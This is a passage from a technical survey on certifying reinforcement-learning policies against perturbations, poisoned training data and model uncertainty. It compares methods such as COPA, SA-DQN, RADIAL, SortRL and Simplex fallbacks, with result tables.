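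*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) outlines the construction behind the theorem. Each of n unknowns between 0 and 1 affects several transitions, and linear constraints connect the unknowns. A very large reward discourages the adversary from choosing fractions, so finding the worst rule amounts to finding a suitable list of zeros and ones. The agent has only one action in every state, so the difficulty comes from certification alone. The construction needs many constraints, so it doesn't settle the case the 2025 paper studies, where a single limit applies to the total change.

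Finding an optimal robust policy takes polynomial time when the uncertainty set is convex and sa-rectangular, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). The same is true if the uncertainty is independent between states but coupled between the actions in each state, although every optimal policy may then be randomized.

A proposed compromise builds all transition probabilities from r shared factors that vary independently. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an iterative algorithm for evaluating policies under the resulting uncertainty sets. However, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a tutorial, proves that policy evaluation can be NP-hard even with a single factor, so the earlier claims of tractability need extra assumptions. It also shows that these sets are equivalent to sa-rectangular ones under suitable assumptions.

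Independence can also make the agent too cautious. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) computes policies for a small grid with penalty cells and one rewarded goal. With a large uncertainty set, the robust policy avoids the path to the goal. The paper's remedy is to limit the attacks during training so that part of the reward stays within reach. This improves measured robustness but doesn't provide a certificate.

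These algorithms also need a table of states, which is impractical for most tasks with a neural policy.

### Certificates that tolerate errors in the next state

With continuous states, an independent model adds an error of at most δ to the next state at every step. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) prove safety under this model by combining a barrier certificate with a Lyapunov function. They train a network V that is at most β at every starting state and at least α at every unsafe state, where α > β. V must also fall by at least a fixed margin μ at each step until the system reaches its goal. The system then can't become unsafe, and it must eventually reach the goal because V has a lower bound.

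The robust version requires the same fall for every state y within δ of the predicted next state f(x, π(x)):

V(x) − V(y) ≥ μ.

This condition is easier to meet if V changes slowly. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of δ can raise V by at most Lδ. A certificate with margin μ under perfect dynamics therefore still holds for any δ below μ/L.

Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train such certificates. One limits L directly, another requires an extra decrease of Lδ on the training states, and the third uses the PGD attack to search for harmful errors. All three use the usual loop of training and counterexample search, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 12 hours. The table gives the largest l∞ error per step that Marabou could certify. The policy balances a pendulum in the first task and steers a spacecraft to a docking point in two dimensions in the second.

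| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Limit on L | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |
| Extra fall of Lδ | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| PGD attack | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |

Limiting L multiplied the certified error by 5.6 for the pendulum and raised it by 83% for docking. The abstract's figure of 4.6 times for the pendulum is the increase rather than the ratio. The formula μ/L alone would certify an error of only about 0.0012 for the pendulum. Marabou certifies more because it checks how V behaves near each next state instead of assuming the steepest possible slope everywhere.

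Limiting L also improved robustness in simulation. When an attacker could add errors of up to 0.03 per step in the docking task, the standard policy succeeded in 41% of runs and the policy with a limited L succeeded in all of them. For the pendulum, with errors of up to 0.01, the standard policy succeeded in 39% of runs, the policy with a limited L in 70%, and the policy trained with PGD in 89%.

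The certified errors are small. One push in CartPole changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so a motor that is 10% too weak causes an error of 0.02 per step, more than any value in the table. The systems are small too, with two state variables for the pendulum and four for docking.

To cover a heavier load or a weaker motor properly, a certificate would have to drop the assumption that every state has the same, independent error. One way is to treat the unknown mass as an extra state variable that never changes. The verifier then keeps the connection between errors in different states, and one certificate can cover a range of masses. But each unknown quantity adds a dimension to the region the verifier must search, and larger regions usually need many more case splits. Wang and colleagues leave wider changes to the dynamics, as well as errors in observations and actions, to future work.

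### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data affects the policy before anyone verifies it. A certificate against such poisoning has to cover every policy that training could produce from any permitted version of the data. Bounding this set of policies directly would mean tracking all possible weights through millions of updates.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, avoid the problem with a vote. Their method applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed log of recorded episodes, or trajectories. It works as follows:

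1. Assign each trajectory to one of u parts, using only the content of that trajectory.
2. Train a separate policy, called a subpolicy, on each part.
3. In each state, let the subpolicies vote and take the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, and replacing one affects at most two, so COPA counts a replacement as two changes. K changes can therefore alter at most K subpolicies. Each altered subpolicy can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the action is safe whenever the winner leads by more than 2K votes. If 50 subpolicies cast 38 votes for "up", 9 for "stay" and 3 for "down", the lead is 29 and the action is safe against up to 14 changes. The proof uses no details of the networks or the training algorithm.

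The table shows results for DQN, a standard way to train Q-networks. Breakout is a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and Highway is a driving simulation. The last two columns give the number of changes that can be made without altering the action, averaged over the steps of an episode.

| Task | Reward, one policy trained on all data | Reward, vote of 50 | Changes tolerated, vote of 30 | Changes tolerated, vote of 50 |
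|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The reward in Breakout varied greatly from run to run, so the drop from 97.6 to 60.3 is uncertain. The tolerance is low probably because Breakout requires frequent changes of direction and the subpolicies disagree about when to make them. In Freeway, nearly all of them vote to move forward most of the time.

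Even a unanimous vote of 50 subpolicies can tolerate changes to no more than 25 trajectories, about 0.02% of the 121,892 in the Freeway log. Tolerating changes to 1% of the log would take more than 2,400 subpolicies, each trained on about 50 trajectories.

Training also takes much more computation. For the Atari games, Wu and colleagues trained each subpolicy for 50 rounds of a million samples, the same as the single policy, so a vote among 50 subpolicies took 50 times as much training. A version that also counts votes from recent steps took 79 seconds to play and certify up to 1,000 steps of Freeway, compared with 2.5 seconds to run one policy.

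Counting votes from recent steps slightly raised the tolerance in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes. In Breakout, counting votes over a fixed window of four steps cut the reward of the 50-policy vote from 60 to 15 because the agent reacted too slowly.

COPA also bounds the total reward with a tree search like CROP's, over 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway. The search requires the set of actions an attacker could cause in each state. This set is easy to compute exactly for the simple vote, but computing it for a vote over several steps is NP-complete. One subpolicy may then have voted for several actions, and an attacker who wants a particular action to win has to corrupt a few subpolicies that together take votes from all its rivals. This contains set cover, the NP-complete problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. Wu and colleagues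 therefore use a larger set of actions, which gives a valid but looser bound.

COPA assumes that the attacker changes only a few trajectories, and this is the main assumption to drop. A badly calibrated sensor could corrupt the whole log, and then every subpolicy would learn from bad data. COPA also assumes that observations are clean once the policy is running. In online learning, where the policy gathers its own data, one bad episode can influence all the later ones, so the subpolicies would have to collect their data separately.

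### Teams of agents

If N agents each have five actions, the team has 5ᴺ joint actions, which is 625 for four agents and almost 10 million for ten. A certificate for the team must cover simultaneous changes to all the agents' observations, and a tree search may have to branch on many joint actions at every step.

In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) apply randomized smoothing to each agent separately. They add noise to the observations 10,000 times and let each agent take the action it chose most often. They then compute the certified radius with CROP's formula, replacing the rescaled Q-values with the probabilities of the agent's two most frequent actions.

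Suppose each of four agents chooses between two actions and picks the same one on 90% of the noisy copies, independently of the others. Each agent then has a radius of 1.28σ. If the joint action is smoothed instead, the most likely joint action has a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%, and all four agents have to share a radius of 0.93σ.

With separate certificates, errors accumulate again. Four agents over 200 steps need 800 statistical tests, and if each has a 1% chance of producing a false certificate, up to eight false certificates can be expected. Mu and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false certificates among those issued. This allows more certificates than guaranteeing that all of them are right, but the guarantee is weaker.

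They also weight each test by the agent's importance, which is how much the team's estimated Q-value depends on that agent's action. An unimportant agent passes its test on weaker evidence, and the search for a reward bound then leaves out its alternative action. If the network underestimates the agent's importance, the bound can be wrong.

When an agent fails its test, the search follows the agent's two most frequent actions, up to a radius at which they together keep at least half of the probability. This step appears to have a gap if the agent has more than two actions. For example, the two could end up with 30% and 25%, while a third action, which the search doesn't follow, wins with 45%.

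Mu and colleagues trained teams on two small grid games, Checkers with two agents and Switch with four. They used either VDN, which adds up the agents' values, or QMIX, which combines them with a network. At σ = 0.1, the VDN team's reported guarantee in Checkers was 79.84 points for l2 perturbations of up to 0.031 per agent, exactly what it scored under attack. The VDN team in Switch had a guarantee of 14 at a radius of 0.036 and scored 14.4 under attack. The QMIX team in Switch had a guarantee of −20 and scored the same under attack, so the bound was tight even though the score was poor.

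All these guarantees assume that every agent belongs to the team and follows its trained policy. On a public road, a self-driving car also has to deal with drivers whose behaviour nobody has certified. These drivers are part of the car's environment, so their behaviour makes its transition rule uncertain. If each driver follows one unknown style throughout, the uncertainty is coupled across states, which is the hard case for a robust Markov decision process. A designer could instead assume that the other drivers may do anything in any state, which makes the uncertainty independent across states and the worst case easier to compute. But the car would then have to be safe even if every other driver were trying to hit it, and in dense traffic, staying parked is probably the only policy that could be certified.

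## Training and designing policies that can be certified

The methods described so far try to prove properties of a finished policy. Because training affects how long a policy takes to verify, designers can also train policies to be easier to verify.

### A bound in the training loss

Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce the temporal-difference (TD) loss, which measures how far Q(s, a) is from R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to it in a method called SA-DQN. Let a* be the best action at s, and let uₐ be an upper bound on Q(s + d, a) − Q(s + d, a*) over the perturbation set. The new loss is

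TD loss + κ · max(largest uₐ, −c),

where κ sets the weight of the penalty and c is a small positive number. If every uₐ is below −c, the bounds already certify the action and the penalty is constant, so it no longer affects the weights. Otherwise gradient descent can lower the bound like any other loss, because the bound is a formula in the network's weights. On Atari games, Zhang and colleagues train for 1.5 million steps without the penalty, raise ε slowly from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million, and finish with half a million steps at the full radius.

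They also tried replacing the bound in the loss with the worst perturbation an attack can find. In Pong, the agent trained this way kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but bound propagation certified none of the agents' actions in any of the four games. With the bound in the loss, the certified share of actions was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. Training against attacks can make a policy robust, but it doesn't train the network to have tight bounds.

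Training took about 15 hours without a penalty, 40 with attacks and 50 with bounds, all on one graphics processor.

The same approach works for continuous actions, where the penalty limits how far the action can move. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the certified limit on the l2 change in the action fell from 3.97 to 0.18, which is still far from a guarantee on reward. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, training cut the certified KL divergence between the action distributions with and without a perturbation from 32 to 0.12. A standard inequality then limits the total variation distance to 0.25, but the reward bound described earlier needs about 0.005.

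### Overlapping actions and worst-case values

SA-DQN penalizes every uncertified action equally, even if the runner-up is just as good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weight the penalty by what a wrong choice would cost. Their method, RADIAL, uses interval bounds to compute a lower limit for the action taken, a, and an upper limit for every other action y. If G is the gap Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) without a perturbation (or 0 if that is negative), the penalty for y is

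G · max(0, upper limit of y − lower limit of a + G/2).

The penalty vanishes once the bounds show that no perturbation can shrink the gap by more than half. In the two-ReLU example from the section on fast bounds, the actions are worth 2.5 and 0 at the centre of the box, and the interval bound on action 2 is 4. The gap G is 2.5, so the penalty is 2.5 · (4 − 2.5 + 1.25), or about 6.9. If the two actions were worth 2.5 and 2.4, G would be 0.1, and the penalty would be small even if their bounds overlapped.

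The full loss is a weighted average of this penalty and the ordinary loss. For continuous actions, RADIAL instead uses a penalty that replaces the probability of each good action with its lower bound and that of each bad action with its upper bound.

A policy with stable actions can still be in a dangerous place. Suppose a robot can walk along a ledge for a reward of 10 or take a detour for 8. One wrong step on the ledge brings the reward down to 0, while a wrong step on the detour costs 1. If training can't make every action on the ledge certifiable, the robot should take the detour. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, teach the agent to make this comparison. Their method, WocaR, trains a second network Q̲ towards the target

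R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′),

where A(s′) contains every action that the bounds can't rule out at the next state. The policy is then trained to prefer actions with a high Q̲ as well as a high ordinary value, and a stability penalty counts most in the states where the choice of action matters most.

An exact solution of this equation would be a valid lower bound on the reward under attack. A trained network approximates that solution with an unknown error, so Q̲ guides training but does not provide a certified bound.

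WocaR learns from experience the agent has already collected, whereas training a second agent as the attacker roughly doubles the number of samples needed. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, Liang and colleagues report that WocaR earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best method that trains an attacker, with about half the samples and half the running time.

### Results on the same games

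The table compares these methods and SortRL on two Atari games. SortRL limits the network's sensitivity through its architecture, as explained below. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) presents SortRL and compiles the figures. The attack is PGD with ten steps per frame, and the last column gives the share of actions certified at an l∞ radius of 1/255, which is one brightness level.

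| Game | Training | Reward, no attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 5/255 | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 99.4% |
| | WocaR | 44,156 | 44,079 | 3,490 | 98.4% |
| | SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 | 99.98% |
| Pong | Ordinary | 21 | −21 | −20.9 | 0% |
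| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 100% |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 89.5% |
| | WocaR | 21 | 21 | −20.7 | 59.1% |
| | SortRL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues measured the 60.2% for SA-DQN, whereas Zhang and colleagues published 47.5%. On the same hardware, RADIAL took 17 hours to train, including the ordinary training, and SA-DQN took 35 hours.

The share of a policy's actions that are certified applies only to the perturbation radius at which it was computed. SA-DQN's Pong agent has every action certified at a radius of 1/255 but loses almost every point at 5/255, while RADIAL's agent has fewer certified actions and still wins 21 to 0.

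Small differences in the certified share matter a great deal for a guarantee over a whole episode. In 1,000 steps of RoadRunner, RADIAL's rate leaves about six uncertified steps and SA-DQN's leaves about 400. With two possible actions at each of those steps, a search like CROP's has 64 paths to follow in one case and about 10¹²⁰ in the other. These counts assume that every path has the same number of uncertified steps, which the altered paths may not. (Zhang and colleagues give the number of paths for n uncertified steps with m actions each as nᵐ, but it should be mⁿ.)

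To avoid the search, Oikarinen and colleagues follow a single path, at each step taking the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds can't exclude. In a short Freeway task, this estimate of the worst case matched the full search exactly at three of five radii, but at the other two it was too optimistic in 3 of 40 episodes, so it can't serve as a certificate. They also avoid calling training methods like theirs "certified defences", as is common, because the training doesn't guarantee anything about observations the agent hasn't seen yet.

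### What tight bounds cost the policy

Robust training often lowers the reward when nobody is attacking. SA-DQN scores 30 in Freeway, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, an ordinary agent outscored the RADIAL agent 5,566 to 4,724 without an attack, and it also scored higher under attacks of up to half the test radius. But Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised the reward without an attack from 5,271 to 6,401 in Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 state variables.

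The two-ReLU example shows where the loss can come from. The decision is already safe, but if nothing else changes, training has to multiply action 2's Q-value by 0.625 before interval bounds can certify action 1. This lowers the true maximum of action 2 from 2 to 1.25, so the network underestimates the action's value by up to 0.75. With the triangle bound of 3, training would need to scale the Q-value down less, and the error would be up to 0.33.

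A network can sometimes avoid this by computing the same function in a way that gives tighter bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2019 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired, with equally accurate interval bounds. That network may be enormous, and the approximation can't always be exact. The same researchers proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval analysis can't prove.

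In experiments on image classifiers, Jovanović and colleagues found in 2021 that tighter relaxations often produce worse networks, even though they demand less unnecessary shrinking. They attribute this partly to jumps in the bounds during training, which gradient descent handles badly. CROWN, for example, usually puts the line z below an unstable ReLU if u is larger than |l|, and the line 0 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, CROWN's lower limit on the ReLU's output drops from 0 to −1, while the interval bound stays at 0.

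The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Zhang and colleagues considered interval bounds too inaccurate for stable training, so they combined them with linear bounds. RADIAL uses interval bounds alone and does better at 5/255 in both games in the table. Because the two methods also use different penalties, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the relaxation.

Larger networks have had less testing. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a bigger image network on 200 levels of Fruitbot, a game with randomly generated levels, and tested it on levels from the full range. The ordinary agent and the RADIAL agent both scored 26.1 without an attack. Under an attack at 5/255, the ordinary agent's score fell to 8.5 and the RADIAL agent's to 25.8. They published no certified shares for these games.

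An agent's measured robustness also depends on the attack used to test it. RADIAL's tests on simulated robots used an attack that pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its original value. Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent earned a reward of 3,443 against that attack, but only 1,236 against one that first learns which actions lower the reward.

### Fewer unstable neurons

For an exact verifier, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the tightness of the first bound. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for each neuron with limits l and u:

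−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive, the neuron is stable, and the penalty is close to −1. If l is −2 and u is 2, the penalty is almost +1, where the curve is nearly flat, so the penalty acts mainly on neurons that are close to being stable. The bounds l and u come from interval arithmetic, which may count a stable neuron as unstable but never misses an unstable one.

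Xiao and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits with an l∞ radius of 0.1. Each row adds one measure to the rows above it.

| Training | Images proven robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Against attacks | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 82% | 22 s |
| Plus removal of small weights | 89% | 12 s |
| Plus removal of some ReLUs | 92% | 6.4 s |
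| Plus the stability penalty | 94% | 0.49 s |

In the first row, the verifier ran on only 100 images, with a limit of an hour per image. In the other rows, the limit was two minutes. Most of the gain came from setting weights to zero or close to it, which simplifies the linear programs the verifier has to solve. The stability penalty then made verification 13 times faster. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at about 99% in the first four rows. Small photographs were harder to verify. At a radius of 8/255, the verifier could prove only 20% of them robust, in 22 seconds on average.

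These were all classifiers, but the penalty doesn't depend on the task, and for a Q-network it would be added to the TD loss. How much it restricts the policy depends on how large a region the certificate has to cover, because a network with no unstable neurons in a box is linear in that box. This hardly matters for a small box around one observation, since the network's slope can still change between boxes. But a barrier certificate covers the whole operating region, and a policy with no unstable neurons there would be a linear controller. That may be enough to balance a pole, but a policy that has to steer around obstacles needs to be nonlinear.

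### A network that cannot change quickly

If no action's score can change by more than L per unit of l∞ change in the observation, the highest-scoring action keeps the highest score under every perturbation smaller than its margin over the runner-up divided by 2L. The factor of 2 is needed because, in the worst case, the highest score falls at rate L while the runner-up's score rises at rate L.

L is hard to compute exactly. The slope of a ReLU network depends on which neurons are on, and the exact constant is the steepest slope that any combination can produce. Searching those combinations is NP-hard, as noted earlier. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers is easy but usually overestimates the constant. In the two-ReLU example, action 2 has a true constant of 2. Each ReLU's input can change at a rate of 2, and the output adds two ReLUs, so the product is 4. Action 1 is constant,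 so its margin of 2.5 at the centre stays positive up to a radius of 1.25, but the product certifies a radius of only 0.625.

SortRL avoids the problem with an architecture whose constant can't exceed 1. Each unit adds a learned bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and outputs

Σᵢ (1 − ρ)ρⁱ⁻¹ · (the i-th largest value),

where ρ is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. The unit learns only its biases. With ρ = 0.5 and biases of 0, the inputs 0.4 and −0.9 give 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.4 = 0.55. The weights sum to less than 1, and neither the absolute value nor the sorting can increase the largest change. If every input changes by at most ε, so does the output. The same holds for the next layer, so the limit doesn't loosen with depth as interval bounds do.

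The certified radius is therefore at least half the margin between the two best scores. The agent already computes those scores, so the certificate needs one subtraction and no bound propagation. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.28, the radius is at least 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels.

Standard reinforcement learning can't train this network directly. Absolute values are never negative, so the outputs drift upwards from layer to layer. Correcting the drift requires a stable average, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide because its training data keep changing. Nie and colleagues instead train an ordinary network first, record its actions in 100,000 game states, and then train the new network to imitate them. A second term in the loss widens the margin wherever the imitation is correct but the margin is still too small. They gradually shift the emphasis from imitation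 to the margin.

Under attacks at 5/255, SortRL lost less than 1.7% of its unattacked performance on the Atari games, compared with about 18% for RADIAL. In Freeway, it scored 27.2 under attacks at 20/255. The table gives certified shares only for 1/255, so the evidence at these larger radii comes only from attacks. Computing a certified share at 5/255 would take almost no extra computation, because it would only require checking which margins exceed 10/255.

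Atari suits this architecture because moving a white ball on a black background changes some pixels by 1, so the network can distinguish the two frames even if its scores change slowly. A dark grey object on black would be much harder to detect. Nie and colleagues also pose a problem in which every possible state has a margin of at least 2ε. In CartPole, no policy that uses both actions can achieve this, because between a state where it pushes left and one where it pushes right, the decision must flip at some point, where the certified radius shrinks to zero.

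### Linear pieces and decision trees

A designer can also replace the ordinary network structure. In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced piecewise linear decision neural networks (PLDNNs), which divide the state space into cells and output the coefficients of one linear control rule for each cell. Because the rule is fixed and linear within a cell, the verifier doesn't need to relax it. Tian and colleagues reported that reachability analysis was up to several hundred times faster than for ordinary networks and gave tighter results.

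Two cells, one on each side of zero, would be enough for the system that doubles its deviation at every step. Systems with more state variables need more cells. With ten intervals per variable, a 12-variable system has 10¹² cells, although the verifier only has to examine those that the closed loop can enter. If the reachable set spreads over many cells, the verifier has to split it among them, and the number of cases grows again.

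A decision tree that tests one variable at a time is even easier to certify. Each leaf covers a box of observations and assigns them all one action. To find the exact l∞ radius, the verifier computes the distance from the observation to each leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. If such a leaf requires a pole angle above 0.05 and the observed angle is 0.02, the distance is at least 0.03. A CartPole tree with 1,000 leaves takes about 8,000 comparisons.

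The trees that Chang and colleagues derive from networks test combinations of variables instead of single variables, so computing each distance requires solving a small linear program. A tree trained only to imitate a network can be much smaller than these exact copies, but the proof doesn't cover the network, so the operator has to run the tree. Neither kind is practical for images, where a single pixel carries very little information.

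### Training against a relaxed verifier

The penalties above apply to one decision at a time. Training can also include a relaxation of the whole closed loop, so that the policy learns to keep its computed reachable sets small.

For example, suppose the policy in the doubling system applies the correction −kx, computed with two ReLUs as before. The true next deviation is then |2 − k| times the current one. Linear bounds without splitting give a factor of 2 − k for k up to 4/3, and k/2 for k between 4/3 and 4.

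| k | True factor per step | Certified factor per step | Certified deviation after two steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Training that minimizes the certified factor ends at k = 4/3, where the verifier can prove without any splits that the deviation shrinks forever. However, the real system then settles more slowly than with k = 2.5, and much more slowly than with k = 2. Setting k = 2 removes any deviation in one step, but this verifier can't prove that the system is then stable. Wang and colleagues' limit on how fast their certificate V changes, described in the previous section, is a milder measure of the same kind.

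A policy trained this way may be easy to certify only with the verifier used in training. Xiao and colleagues point to two methods of certified training for image classifiers, each of which worked much worse on networks trained for the other. A failed proof by a different verifier would therefore be weak evidence that the policy is unsafe.

### Certifying the backup instead of the policy

Safety in the strict sense doesn't require verifying the large policy. Control engineers have long used the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method for linear programs), which combines an unverified main controller, a simple certified backup, and a rule for switching between them.

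Suppose the backup has a barrier certificate for a set C of safe states, so that the system stays in C as long as the backup is in control. At each step, the rule checks whether the main policy's proposed action is certain to lead to a state in C. If so, the system takes that action, and otherwise it takes the backup's. Either way the next state is in C, so by induction the system stays safe for episodes of any length. This proof holds for any main policy, including one with billions of parameters.

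In the doubling system, the backup can be the correction −2.5x, which was certified earlier for deviations up to 1 and sensor errors up to 0.1. The switching rule uses the same faulty sensor, so it must allow for every state consistent with the reading. Twice the true deviation may differ from twice the reading by up to 0.2, so the rule accepts a correction u only if twice the reading plus u is between −0.8 and 0.8. At a reading of 0.6, it accepts any u from −2.0 to −0.4.

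This arrangement certifies safety but not reward. An attacker who makes safe proposals look unsafe can keep the backup in control, which limits the system to the reward the backup can earn. The designer also has the difficult task of finding a simple controller, a set C and an accurate model of the environment. If C is small, the rule will reject many good actions. A robot with cameras also needs a proven limit on the error of its position estimate, which requires verifying an image network.

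SortRL's margin could be used in a rule that needs no model. The main policy acts when the margin at the received observation is above 2ε, and the backup takes over otherwise. A margin that large means the main policy would choose the same action at the true state, so an attacker can't make it take a different one. That action may still be unsafe, so this rule can't replace the check on C.

### Tests on larger policies

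Most of these results come from small networks, a few Atari games or image classifiers. For each approach, the table gives an experiment that would show whether it extends to larger policies.

| Approach | What remains unproved | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds in the loss | That certified shares stay high for larger networks and new situations | Measure certified shares on unseen Fruitbot levels at 1/255 and 5/255, doubling the network's width several times |
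| ReLU stability | That it speeds up verification of policies at equal reward | Train Pensieve and CMARS with and without the penalty, and count the questions that time out |
| Built-in Lipschitz limit | A guaranteed reward at large radii | Search all possible paths of a full Freeway game at 5/255 with a SortRL agent |
| Linear pieces and trees | That the number of cells or leaves stays manageable | Match an ordinary network's reward in Ant (111 state variables) and Humanoid (376), then verify 100 steps |
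| Relaxed verifier in training | That the proof doesn't depend on one relaxation | Train a quadrotor policy with one verifier, certify it with another, and repeat with wider networks |
| Runtime fallback | How much reward survives an attack on the switching rule | Run a vision-language-action policy with a certified backup in simulation, and record how often an attacker can force the switch |
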